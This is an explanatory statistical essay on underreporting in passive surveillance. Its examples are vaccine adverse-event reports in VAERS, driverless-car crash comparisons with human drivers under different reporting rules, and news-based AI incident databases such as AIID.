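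The ratio also depends on how each study defined a case. For the shingles and HPV vaccines, the VAERS figure includes every report coded as anaphylaxis, whether or not the patient met the standard case definition. Many reports cannot be confirmed on review. *Post-licensure safety surveillance of 9-valent human papillomavirus vaccine* found 42 reports of possible GBS after a newer HPV vaccine, but 28 of them contained too little information or did not fit the diagnosis.

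If false reports arrive at a rate f per dose, the expected number of reports becomes

μ = E(λp + f),

and dividing the reporting rate by λ gives p + f/λ instead of p. The result can exceed 100%, which is impossible for a probability. Tadrous (2010), in *Assessing the Sensitivity of the Canadian Adverse Event Following Immunization Surveillance System*, obtained 136% for anaphylaxis after influenza vaccine. Either some of those reports did not describe anaphylaxis, or the expected rate that Tadrous took from the literature was too low for Canada.

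### Severe reactions are more likely to be reported

Miller and colleagues chose two conditions that usually put people in hospital, and p is far lower for mild reactions. Rosenthal and Chen (1995), in *The reporting sensitivities of two passive surveillance systems for vaccine adverse events*, had applied the same kind of ratio to a wider range of reactions and found that VAERS received reports of 68% of cases of paralytic polio caused by the live oral polio vaccine, but under 1% of rashes after MMR vaccine.

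Headaches after smallpox vaccination are an even more extreme case. According to *Neurologic adverse events associated with smallpox vaccination in the United States*, one study found 95 headaches in VAERS among 665,000 vaccinated people. Another study, which actively followed 526 military personnel, also found 95. If the two groups had headaches equally often, VAERS received about one report for every 1,260 headaches.

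Voluntary reporting makes the typical reaction look much more severe than it is. Suppose that 25% of serious reactions are reported, but only 1% of all others. Although 14.2% of VAERS reports are serious, only about 0.7% of reactions would then be serious.

But severe reactions aren't always reported. Miller and colleagues suggest that GBS after seasonal influenza vaccine had a low p partly because the neurologists and intensive-care doctors who treat it rarely give vaccines and may not know that the patient has had one. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a drug reaction that destroys large areas of skin, is often fatal and hard to overlook. Yet *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases in which only 4% had reached the national reporting programme.

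An institution's rules can also affect how many cases are reported. After the 2009 pandemic vaccine, VAERS received 3.35 reports of GBS per million vaccinated men aged 17 to 44 in the US military, compared with 0.93 per million among civilian men of the same age. Miller and colleagues think military reporting policy may explain the gap, but chance could explain part of it, since there were only five military and eight civilian cases. Both estimates of p may also be too low, because GBS is rarer in young adults and the Datalink rate covers all ages.

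For medicines in general, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared a voluntary system with more intensive data collection. Median underreporting was 94% (a p of 6%), and the middle half of the results ran from 82% to 98%. Five general-practice studies had a median of 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in five hospital studies the median was 95% even for serious reactions. Across 19 studies of a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median was 85%.

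So p for a serious reaction could plausibly be 5% or 50%, and researchers have to measure it for the specific reaction they are studying. Attention to a reaction seems to affect p. *Anaphylactic Reactions to COVID-19 Vaccines*, a more recent analysis, used VAERS and another large database and found anaphylaxis rates that agreed well with population-based data. If the populations were comparable, p must have been far above the 13% to 27% typical of older vaccines. Doctors were watching for anaphylaxis from the first weeks of covid vaccination, so a high p is believable, but researchers can't assume one for a reaction that nobody expects.

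### Estimating the total from two incomplete lists

Where no complete set of medical records exists, researchers can use two incomplete lists instead, with a method from ecology called capture–recapture. To count the fish in a lake, an ecologist catches some, marks them and lets them go. The share of marked fish in a later catch estimates the share of the lake's fish that the ecologist caught the first time.

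Suppose that a voluntary system contains 60 patients with some reaction and a search of hospital records finds 40, with 24 patients on both lists. If being on one list has no bearing on being on the other, the 40 hospital patients are a fair sample of all patients. The voluntary system contains 24 of them, so its p is about 60%, and its 60 reports imply 100 cases. With n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the lists and m for the overlap, this is the Lincoln–Petersen formula:

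N = n₁n₂/m.

The lists name 76 different patients between them, so an estimated 24 are on neither.

The formula tends to overestimate when numbers are small, and it gives no answer at all when m is zero. Chapman's version largely corrects this:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1.

In the example it gives 99, with a 95% interval of roughly 81 to 117. The choice of formula matters more for rare events. For lists of six and four patients with one in common, Lincoln–Petersen gives 24 and Chapman gives 16.5. If they had no patient in common, Chapman would give 34, but an estimate from lists that don't overlap is not very reliable.

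In *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001), Verstraeten, Baughman and colleagues used this approach for intussusception, in which one part of an infant's bowel folds into another and blocks it. They linked VAERS to data from two studies of a rotavirus vaccine that caused the condition, and estimated p for VAERS at 47%.

The weak point is the assumption that the lists are independent. In a hypothetical set of 200 cases, 100 occurred where doctors had read a warning about the vaccine. Each of these has an 80% chance of appearing on each list, while each of the other 100 has a 20% chance. On average, each list contains 100 cases and 68 appear on both, 64 of them from places where doctors had read the warning. Lincoln–Petersen gives 100 × 100/68, or about 147. The estimate misses more than a quarter of the cases because the warning made the same cases more likely to appear on both lists.

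In general, with large numbers, the formula gives approximately

N × p̄₁p̄₂/(p̄₁p̄₂ + c),

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average chances of appearing on each list and c is the covariance between them. Anything that makes a case more conspicuous to both lists makes c positive and the estimate too low. If doctors who have reported a case to one system feel no need to report it to the other, c is negative and the estimate is too high. When one list comes from an active search that finds every case with the same probability, c is zero, however erratic the other list is. A careful search of a random sample of hospitals is therefore worth more than a second voluntary system.

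Whichever lists are chosen, the estimate misses cases that could never have appeared on either. If the example included another 100 patients who never saw a doctor, the lists and their overlap would be the same, so the estimate would stay at 147 even though the total would rise to 300 cases.

### Reports that follow publicity

Publicity can multiply the number of reports even after exposure has ended. The rotavirus vaccine went on sale in the United States in 1998, and by 7 July 1999 VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants. CDC published these findings on 16 July and recommended postponing further use, and the manufacturer stopped distribution. Zhou and colleagues report that VAERS had 121 reports by the end of December. All the infants were vaccinated before 17 July, so nearly the same doses had led to eight times as many reports.

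If the 47% estimate applies to those 121 reports, there were about 257 cases, and VAERS had received only 6% of them when CDC issued its warning. The true share was probably somewhat higher, because some infants vaccinated in early July had not yet fallen ill.

Epidemiologists call this stimulated reporting. Many of the extra reports describe real cases that doctors had seen earlier but not connected with the vaccine, and these bring the count closer to the true number. It is a mistake to treat the increase as a rise in λ, or to compare report counts for a vaccine in the news with those for one that is not.

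Reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome after influenza vaccine rose from 23 in the 1991–92 season to 40 in 1992–93 and 80 in 1993–94. A follow-up study found that the vaccine's risk did not increase between the last two seasons, although reports had doubled.

### The clotting disorder after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

On 13 April 2021, the CDC and FDA recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's covid vaccine. Americans had received about 6.8 million doses, and VAERS had six reports of women with low platelet counts and clots in the veins that drain the brain, or 0.88 cases per million doses. When the FDA restricted the vaccine in May 2022, it reported a total of 60 confirmed cases, or 3.23 per million doses, 3.7 times the earlier rate.

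Random variation in a small count explains only part of the difference. If every case had been reported, the 95% upper bound on the rate, based on six reports, would be 11.8/6.8, or 1.7 per million, about half the later rate.

Part of the increase came from a wider case definition. Investigators started with brain clots, then switched to thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS), which includes clots elsewhere in the body when the patient also has a low platelet count. Ten days after the pause began, CDC presented 15 TTS cases to its vaccine advisers, 12 of them with brain clots.

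| Date and definition | Cases | Doses, millions | Cases per million doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2021, brain clots | 6 | 6.8 | 0.88 |
| 23 April 2021, brain clots | 12 | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| 23 April 2021, all TTS | 15 | 8.0 | 1.9 |
| March 2022, all TTS | 60 | 18.6 | 3.23 |

(The last number of doses is calculated from the FDA's count and rate.) Within those ten days, the new definition raised the rate by a quarter. Additional brain clots caused a larger rise, of 70%. New vaccinations can't account for that rise, because they had almost stopped. Even the extra 1.2 million doses must mostly have been late entries.

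Some of the new reports would have arrived even without the pause, because the clots typically appeared one to two weeks after the injection and a doctor then had to diagnose them and file a report. Others arrived because the pause was widely covered in the news, and doctors who saw a patient with a severe headache now knew to check the platelet count. The dates on each report can help separate these two effects. An analyst would count only patients who fell ill before the pause, then use the usual reporting delay for other serious reactions to predict how many of their reports were still to come. If VAERS normally has 60% of such reports by that stage, six reports imply an eventual total of ten. If 12 arrive, the extra two are probably due to publicity. With numbers this small, the split is very uncertain.

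Between April 2021 and March 2022, the count of clotting cases rose by 45. At the April rate, the 10.6 million additional doses would have produced 20 cases. The other 25 may include late reports and cases that doctors would have missed earlier, or the later recipients may have been at higher risk. A later review of more than 17 million doses, listed in CDC's *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) Publications*, again confirmed the clotting risk.

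### Coincidence and the expected number of cases

A report that an illness followed a vaccination does not show that the vaccine caused it. The CDC warns users of its public database, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), that the number of reports alone is not evidence of causation. American infants receive many of their vaccines between two and six months of age, when sudden infant death is also most common. Zhou and colleagues describe a review of 206 deaths reported to VAERS in 1990 and 1991, in which reviewers attributed one death to a vaccine.

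The objection is correct about any single report, but a group of reports can be compared with the number that coincidence would produce. The expected number of coincidental cases is

X = b × D × w,

where b is the background rate of the illness per person per year, D the number of people vaccinated, and w the length of the period after vaccination, in years. If the vaccine multiplies the risk during that period by R, and every report describes a real case, the observed number of reports O will be about pRX. Hence

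O/X = pR.

Apart from chance, R must be at least O/X, since p can't exceed 1. Underreporting can therefore hide a vaccine's effect in this comparison but can't create one.

For the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, suppose that 10 people in a million develop a clot in the brain's veins each year. Among 6.8 million recipients, we would expect 2.6 cases by chance in two weeks. Six reports would be only weak evidence against the vaccine, since six or more would occur by chance about 5% of the time. But if one in twenty such patients normally has low platelets, the expected number of cases with both a clot and low platelets is 0.13, and O/X is 46. The probability of six such cases occurring by chance is then below one in 100 million.

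Investigators had a reason to choose this combination before seeing the six reports, because European doctors had already described it after AstraZeneca's covid vaccine, which uses similar technology. If they had chosen it after seeing the reports, the calculation would be suspect, because almost any group of patients has some unusual feature in common.

Other vaccines in the same system provide a further check. CDC counted two confirmed cases of TTS after more than 367 million doses of the mRNA covid vaccines. The rate for the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was about 590 times as high. For differences in reporting alone to explain that gap, p for the mRNA vaccines would have to be below 0.2%, even though doctors across the country were looking for clots after covid vaccines.

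A low value of O/X is much less informative. In the study of influenza vaccine and GBS that followed the rise in reports, the vaccine multiplied the risk by 1.7 and added slightly more than one case per million people, which implies about 1.5 coincidental cases per million. At that rate, about 183 coincidental cases would have followed the 121.9 million doses of the 2012–13 season. VAERS received 72 reports, so O/X is 0.39. If p is between the 12% and 64% that Miller and colleagues found for GBS, R could be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.3, so the low ratio does not show that the vaccine prevents GBS.

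Coincidental cases can also reveal poor reporting. In *COVID-19 vaccine-related adverse events following immunization in the WHO Western Pacific Region*, eight of the 21 countries and areas that used AstraZeneca's vaccine reported no GBS. In the other 13, the reported rate ranged from 0.93 to 11.59 cases per million doses. Some of the eight may have given too few doses to expect a case. But a country that vaccinated 10 million people should see about 15 cases of GBS by coincidence. If it received no reports, p is at most 20% by the zero-count formula (3.0/15).

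## Driverless cars and human drivers under different reporting rules

VAERS is an incomplete record of the product under suspicion, whereas with driverless cars the less complete record is that of the alternative, human driving. American operators must report their driverless cars' crashes to a federal regulator, and the cars carry sensors that register even light contact, so p is close to 1. Human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police. An analyst who divided each count by the miles driven would conclude that the robotaxis of Waymo, an American operator, crash almost twice as often as people do. Researchers who matched the reporting thresholds of the two records found that the robotaxis crash about a third as often as people do.

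### What each record contains

In 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a Standing General Order that requires named companies to report crashes in which an automated system was engaged at impact or in the 30 seconds before. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles, which do all the driving within set conditions and need no human supervisor. Until June 2025, operators of such vehicles had to report any contact that caused or allegedly caused damage, however slight. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. California has had a similar rule for test cars since 2014, and the next section uses filings under that rule to measure how many crashes reach the news.

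A human driver's crash enters a state database only if the police write a report. The law usually requires reporting if the crash injures someone or causes more than $1,000 in damage. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites an estimate by Blincoe and co-authors (2023) that in 2019 the police never heard about more than half of all American crashes, and about a third of those that injured someone. The figure for all crashes includes both crashes below the damage threshold and crashes that drivers should have reported. Injury crashes must be reported whatever the damage, so the missing third is strictly underreporting, and p for injury crashes is about 0.68.

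Using the same dollar threshold for both groups would not make their crash reports fully comparable. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that a light knock can break an expensive sensor, which pushes the damage to a driverless car over $1,000 in a crash where an ordinary car would need only a new bumper. Companies also have more to lose than private drivers if they fail to report a crash, and drivers may choose not to report one to avoid a higher insurance premium.

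The two records can also differ in what they count. In 2022, American police reported 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. An operator counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. As Waymo notes, using 1.9 would make a fleet that drives exactly as well as people look much worse.

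### How the 2025 amendment broke the series

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) raised the reporting threshold for operators, effective 16 June 2025. It gives them five days to report any crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, leads to a tow-away, or involves a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. They have to report other crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. They have to report less damaging crashes only if the driverless car was the sole vehicle involved or itself struck something.

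Light knocks from other cars, which used to make up most of the record, therefore no longer count. In the sample that Teoh and colleagues analysed, 528 of 736 crashes were ones in which the driverless car was not the striking vehicle and the impact was too minor for a police report. Removing all 528 would cut the count by 72% without any change in how the cars drove, and would raise the share of crashes in which the driverless car did the striking from 9% to 33%. The actual effect should be smaller, because some of those crashes involved a cyclist or costly damage and would still count.

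Waymo (2025) stopped publishing its comparison for crashes with any damage because no record of human drivers' crashes uses the same uneven threshold. It expects its comparisons for injuries and airbags to be unaffected. That is clearly right for airbags, but a few injury crashes may go unreported. For example, if another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi, causing $500 of damage and a sore neck that needs no hospital visit, the crash meets none of the criteria above. About half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, so even slightly less complete reporting of these could make its recent injury figures look better than they should.

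The safest way to compare years before and after the amendment is to count only crashes that both versions of the order cover, just as volcanologists count only eruptions large enough for the record of them to be considered complete. NHTSA publishes the reports made under each version in separate files.

The amendment also ended the requirement that operators file a monthly report even when they had no crashes, as NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains. A missing report can now mean either that an operator had no crashes or that it failed to report them. NHTSA considers the order an early-warning mechanism for defects rather than a source of comparable crash rates. After reading 14 public comments, it decided to keep the current requirements, though it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

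### Recoding driverless crashes by a human standard

Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In a July 2026 preprint, they aligned the reporting thresholds by removing from the operators' record any crash a human driver would not have reported. They started with all Level 4 reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and narrowed them down in several steps.

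| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Records in the federal file | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation engaged | 736 |
| Possibly serious enough for a police report | 159 |
| Of these, crashes of Waymo cars | 89 |
| Of these, crashes with no human driver in the car | 64 |

Most of the duplicates were updates to earlier reports or reports of the same crash by two companies. For example, General Motors and Cruise, the robotaxi company it owned, each filed a report for every Cruise incident. The next step removed 239 incidents that took place off public roads, happened under manual control or weren't really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. Two more had narratives too incomplete to judge.

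For each remaining crash, the three researchers read the operator's account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known brand. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, the researchers usually judged the crash not reportable. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the rest. They put 80 crashes in the "yes" category and 79 in "maybe", and counted both, which together make up 22% of the sample.

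The study found 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars, but λ can be calculated only for Waymo, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same cities and years had 901,525 in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. The human figures exclude freeways because Waymo's driverless cars didn't yet use them. Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

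The cities differ considerably. The intervals below are exact Poisson intervals calculated from the study's counts.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles, millions | Waymo crashes per million miles (95% interval) | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 (0.75–1.56) | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 (1.01–2.30) | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 (0.43–2.53) | 4.01 |
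| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 (0.44–13.0) | 3.48 |

Austin had only two crashes, too few to estimate the rate there reliably. San Francisco matters more, because Waymo's rate was only 35% below the human rate and the interval nearly reaches the human rate. One possible reason for the small gap is that Californian police data miss many crashes with only property damage, a problem Waymo mentions in its release notes. That can't be the whole explanation, since Los Angeles is in the same state and has a much higher human rate. Geography probably contributes too, because the human figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the denser city itself.

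The human mileage is uncertain too. Official figures rose by 29% in San Francisco between 2023 and 2024 but fell by 18% in Phoenix, and the researchers suspect a data error or a change in how states report. Eighty per cent of Waymo's miles date from 2024, so an error in that year would matter, though basic checks did not change the study's conclusions. At the human rate for each city and year, Waymo's miles would have produced about 206 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 69% fewer, so the overall result does not come from averaging cities with different traffic.

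### How far the result depends on judgement

The 60% to 75% interval accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that the researchers misjudged which crashes a person would report. They describe this possibility as perhaps the study's main limitation. Their tables allow a rough check of how much such errors could change the result.

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
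|---|---|---|---|
| Every crash in the sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Waymo's crash rate would equal the human rate only if about 203 of the 372 crashes were reportable, which is 55% rather than the 17% the researchers accepted. An error that large is hard to believe, because most of the crashes they excluded were scrapes and slow bumps.

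A smaller error is quite possible. Operators noted police involvement in 16% of the crashes coded "no", 42% of the "maybes" and 68% of the "yeses". Teoh and colleagues infer that their method was conservative, because many of the crashes they counted had no noted police involvement. But the "no" group is by far the largest, so 16% of it is 92 crashes. Across all three groups, the percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 that the researchers counted. If the same percentages hold for driverless Waymo cars, the police were involved in about 83 of their crashes, and their rate of such crashes is 59% below the human rate instead of 68%. Even 59% may be too low, since police may attend a minor incident because a car without a driver is blocking the road.

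Blincoe and co-authors' estimate implies that the police hear about 68% of human drivers' injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged only 41 of 75 driverless crashes with a minor, moderate or serious injury reportable, or 55%. Operators may report slighter injuries than people mention in surveys, or the coding may have been a little lenient. Scaling up Waymo's injury crash count to match 68% would reduce its advantage from 81% to 77%.

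Some comparisons by crash type rest on very few events. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle only twice, a rate 91% below the human one, with an interval from 63% to 98% below. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 13 times, a rate 40% below the human one, but the interval just includes zero difference. Waymo's estimated rate of crashes with cyclists, based on three crashes, was slightly higher than the human rate.

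The method will also become impractical as fleets grow. Three people read 975 accounts to identify 64 usable crashes, and Waymo has since driven more than four times as many miles as the study covered. The researchers want NHTSA to mark one main record per crash, describe damage in standard terms and require every operator to report its mileage.

### Adding the missing human crashes

The alternative is to leave the driverless record unchanged and divide the human one by p. Waymo does this for injury crashes. It uses Blincoe and co-authors' figure that 32% of these crashes go unreported, and divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%.

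By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's published rate was 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers after the correction, a reduction of 82%. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. An error in p therefore can't change the conclusion that Waymo's rate is lower, because p can't exceed 1 and any lower value raises the estimated human rate.

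For crashes with only property damage, the correction for underreporting is large and poorly known. Waymo's page gives the unreported share as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, citing the same study. Correcting the police count means multiplying it by 2.5 with the first figure or 3.3 with the second. If police record 3 such crashes per million miles of human driving, the corrected human rate is either 7.5 or 9.9. A driverless fleet with a rate of 8 would then crash more often than human drivers by the first estimate and less often by the second.

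Teoh and colleagues' more basic objection is that the method treats unreported human crashes as similar to the minor contacts that operators report. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions between vehicles or with objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. A person might not notice such a contact, let alone mention it in the phone survey behind Blincoe and co-authors' estimate. Scaling up the human count can't account for crashes missing from both police records and the survey.

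The area used for the human crash rate can matter more than p. Waymo weights its human rates towards the parts of each city where its own cars drive, and its corrected rate for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. The IIHS rate for the wider urban area is 1.27. Without the 47% correction, Waymo's figure is still 3.6 times as high. Waymo's advantage in injury crashes in San Francisco is 90% by its own method and 76% by the IIHS method. Neither area is obviously wrong, but an analyst who used dense city streets for one group and a whole metropolitan region for the other would mistake a difference in location for a difference in driving.

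### Counting only serious crashes

A third approach is to compare only crashes that both records should contain. Airbag deployments and serious injuries are hard to hide, so p should be fairly high on both sides and the threshold is nearly the same. Waymo reports 0.29 crashes per million miles in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, compared with 1.61 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. It does not correct for unreported human crashes because nobody has estimated how many there are. Any missing crashes would make the human rate too low, so the comparison would understate the reduction.

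The approach discards most of the data. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55. That implies about 3 crashes, compared with an expected 58. By Hanley's table, the 95% upper bound for three events is 7.75, still 87% below the human figure, so even this small count is strong evidence. But the count depends on police reports that Waymo requests after crashes. When a report hasn't arrived in time for publication, Waymo marks the outcome as unknown. If one of these crashes turned out to be serious, the rate would rise by a third.

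Empty cars complicate comparisons based on injuries, because a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can be hurt. Of the 64 driverless crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a Waymo with nobody inside, and 25 of those 31 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes involving an occupied Waymo. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the software drives better. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is about the same as the reduction in injury crashes.

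Insurance claims offer another comparison with a similar threshold for both groups, since someone has to think a loss is worth claiming for. Waymo describes a study of 25 million driverless miles, a follow-up to research led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with human-driven cars of recent model years, the reductions were 86% and 90%. All of these methods find a large reduction, which is reassuring because a mistake in the IIHS coding would not affect the insurance data. However, they share the weakness of relying on mileage figures supplied by Waymo.

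### What zero deaths in 50 million miles proves

The operators' reports for 2021 to 2024 contained no fatal crash of a Level 4 car. Teoh and colleagues assumed that none was missing, because a death would have attracted heavy press coverage. For a fatal crash on a public street this is a reasonable assumption, so p can be taken as 1. The upper bound for Waymo's driverless cars is then

3.0/(50 million miles) = 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

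Human drivers in the same cities had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. The driverless cars' record of zero in 50 million miles is therefore compatible with a rate 2.7 times the human one. A group of average human drivers would be expected to have 1.1 involvements over that distance, and would have about a one in three chance of having none.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death for its record to be convincing. They took the American death rate, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and found the distance at which the upper bound on the fleet's rate would fall to that level: 3.0/1.09 times 100 million, or 275 million miles. Their benchmark is about half the 2.2 above, partly because it counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes, and partly because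 it includes freeways, which are safer per mile. With 2.2 as the benchmark, 136 million miles would be enough.

A fleet with half the human death rate would probably fail this test, because it would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none. Estimating the rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. An analyst needs roughly 96 deaths to estimate it to within about 20%, and a fleet with the human death rate would take 8.8 billion miles to reach that number.

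Waymo's 271.3 million miles almost reach Kalra and Paddock's distance, but its record now includes a death. *Data*, a newspaper analysis of the federal reports from June 2025 to May 2026, found that a motorcyclist died in September 2025 after he ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by another car. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the crash still has to count because the human rate also includes crashes in which the driver was not at fault.

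Other fatal crashes may fall outside those twelve months. Waymo's combined total of serious injuries and deaths is about three, so the number of fatal crashes is probably between one and three. At the human rate of 2.2, there would have been about six.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | Chance of so few at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 2% |
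| 2 | 2.3 | 6% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 15% |

There would be fairly good evidence that Waymo's rate is below the human one if it had one fatal crash, but not if it had three. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes, and it doesn't publish them as a separate category.

The 95% reduction in serious crashes may not apply to deaths, because three serious crashes are too few to show whether Waymo's are fatal as often as human drivers' are. Judging from the two benchmarks, roughly one in ten serious crashes among human drivers is fatal. If the same held for Waymo, three serious crashes would include 0.3 fatal ones on average, and at least one would be fatal about 27% of the time. The known death is therefore compatible with the human pattern, but also with one in which Waymo avoids most survivable crashes but not the violent ones that other drivers cause.

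The choice of operator also affects the count. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Teoh and colleagues judge that this crash and Cruise's 2023 crash in San Francisco were enough to shut down the companies' programmes. Operators tend to stop driving after a terrible crash, so those still adding miles are partly selected for having avoided one. Waymo's record can support a claim about Waymo, but using it to bound the rate for driverless cars in general would leave out the companies that failed.

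### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, according to *Waymo Spotlights Safety Record*. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. California banned Cruise's driverless cars later that month, and in 2024 NHTSA announced a consent order with Cruise over its failure to report the crash fully.

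The crash entered the record, so it counts as reported under the definition of p used so far, and the count of Cruise's crashes was correct. But while another driver largely caused the initial impact, the car's driving system caused the dragging, which showed a fault that could recur. Anyone searching the first reports for cars that moved off with a person trapped beneath them would have found none. For that class of harm, p was zero, even though reporting was mandatory and penalties for incomplete reports now run to $27,874 a day for each violation.

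This matters for the IIHS method because its coders relied almost entirely on the operators' own accounts. Operators had redacted parts of nearly all of these accounts and blacked out some entirely. The coders judged 35% of Cruise's crashes police-reportable, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Cruise's cars may have had worse crashes, or the company may have reported fewer of its minor ones, which would also raise the share. The reports can't show which without Cruise's mileage or an independent search of its vehicle logs.

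## AI incident databases built from news reports

Most counts of AI harms come from the news because most companies that build or use AI have not had to report the harms their systems cause. Researchers usually take these counts from the AI Incident Database (AIID), which volunteers and editors compile by hand, or from the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which is largely automated. Operators of driverless cars must report their crashes, so researchers can compare those reports with news coverage to estimate how much a news-based record leaves out.

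### How an event becomes an entry

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes how AIID works. Anyone can submit a news article through a public web form, and editors review it before it enters the database. An incident is an alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Contributors have to make a plausible argument for the harm but don't have to prove it. Most contributors have submitted one article, but a handful have submitted hundreds, so the contents of AIID depend partly on what a few people happen to read. The most active contributors are current or former editors.

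The OECD's monitor uses software to find news articles about AI incidents and group those that describe the same event. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* put the monitor's growth in 2025 at about 330 reports a month, roughly eleven times the rate at which AIID lists incidents for that year. Much of the gap comes from the difference in method. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) drew its 499 incidents from AIID and AIAAIC, a similar hand-checked collection. It excluded the OECD's monitor because of its automatic curation and broader definition of an incident.

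An event enters the AI Incident Database (AIID) only if somebody notices the harm, connects it with AI and makes it public. Then a journalist has to write about it, a contributor has to find the article, and an editor has to accept it. If half of the remaining events passed each of these six steps, fewer than 2% would become entries.

Well-publicised events can be overcounted, since one crash can produce dozens of articles. In March 2025, AIID contained 4,743 reports about 962 incidents, with between 1 and 58 reports per incident. AIID groups the articles so that each incident counts once, but an analyst who counted articles would mostly be measuring press interest. Editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. If twenty pupils use the same app to make fake nude pictures of classmates, the database could reasonably list one incident or twenty.

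The number of articles per incident is not a reliable basis for estimating how many incidents AIID lacks, because incidents differ enormously in how newsworthy they are. Analysts have made this kind of estimate from duplicate reports by city residents. AIID has 4.9 articles per incident on average. If articles about every incident arrived at random and at the same rate, that average would imply that only 0.8% of incidents had no article. The comparison with California's filings below shows that this figure can't be right. Incidents with 58 articles raise the average but provide no information about those that no newspaper would cover.

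### Why the annual counts are not rates

AIID lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. The count would rise this much with λ unchanged if people used AI 55% more in 2025. It would also rise this much if p went from 10% to 15.5%, perhaps because more journalists were covering AI. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, expect people to conclude from such counts that AI is becoming more hazardous when it is only becoming more common.

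The database's total is also a poor measure of how often incidents occur, because editors add some incidents years after they happen. The total was 962 in March 2025 and 1,200 that October. By 27 July 2026 it was 1,597 (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026, *The AI incident disclosure shadow*). Editors thus added about 33 incidents a month in the first interval and 42 in the second.

Reporting delays also differ between classes of harm. News reports about driverless cars lagged the events by 170 days on average, whereas half of the incidents since 2021 involving deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people) were in the news within a day. Counts for recent months will therefore undercount driverless car incidents more than deepfake incidents.

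Such caveats are easily lost in news coverage. Abraham and colleagues report that a post on AIID's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud a "default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale.

### News entries against compulsory crash filings

California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report each collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the driverless-car incidents in AIID. Each month, AIID had 0 to 4 incidents, while the DMV received up to 22 collision reports.

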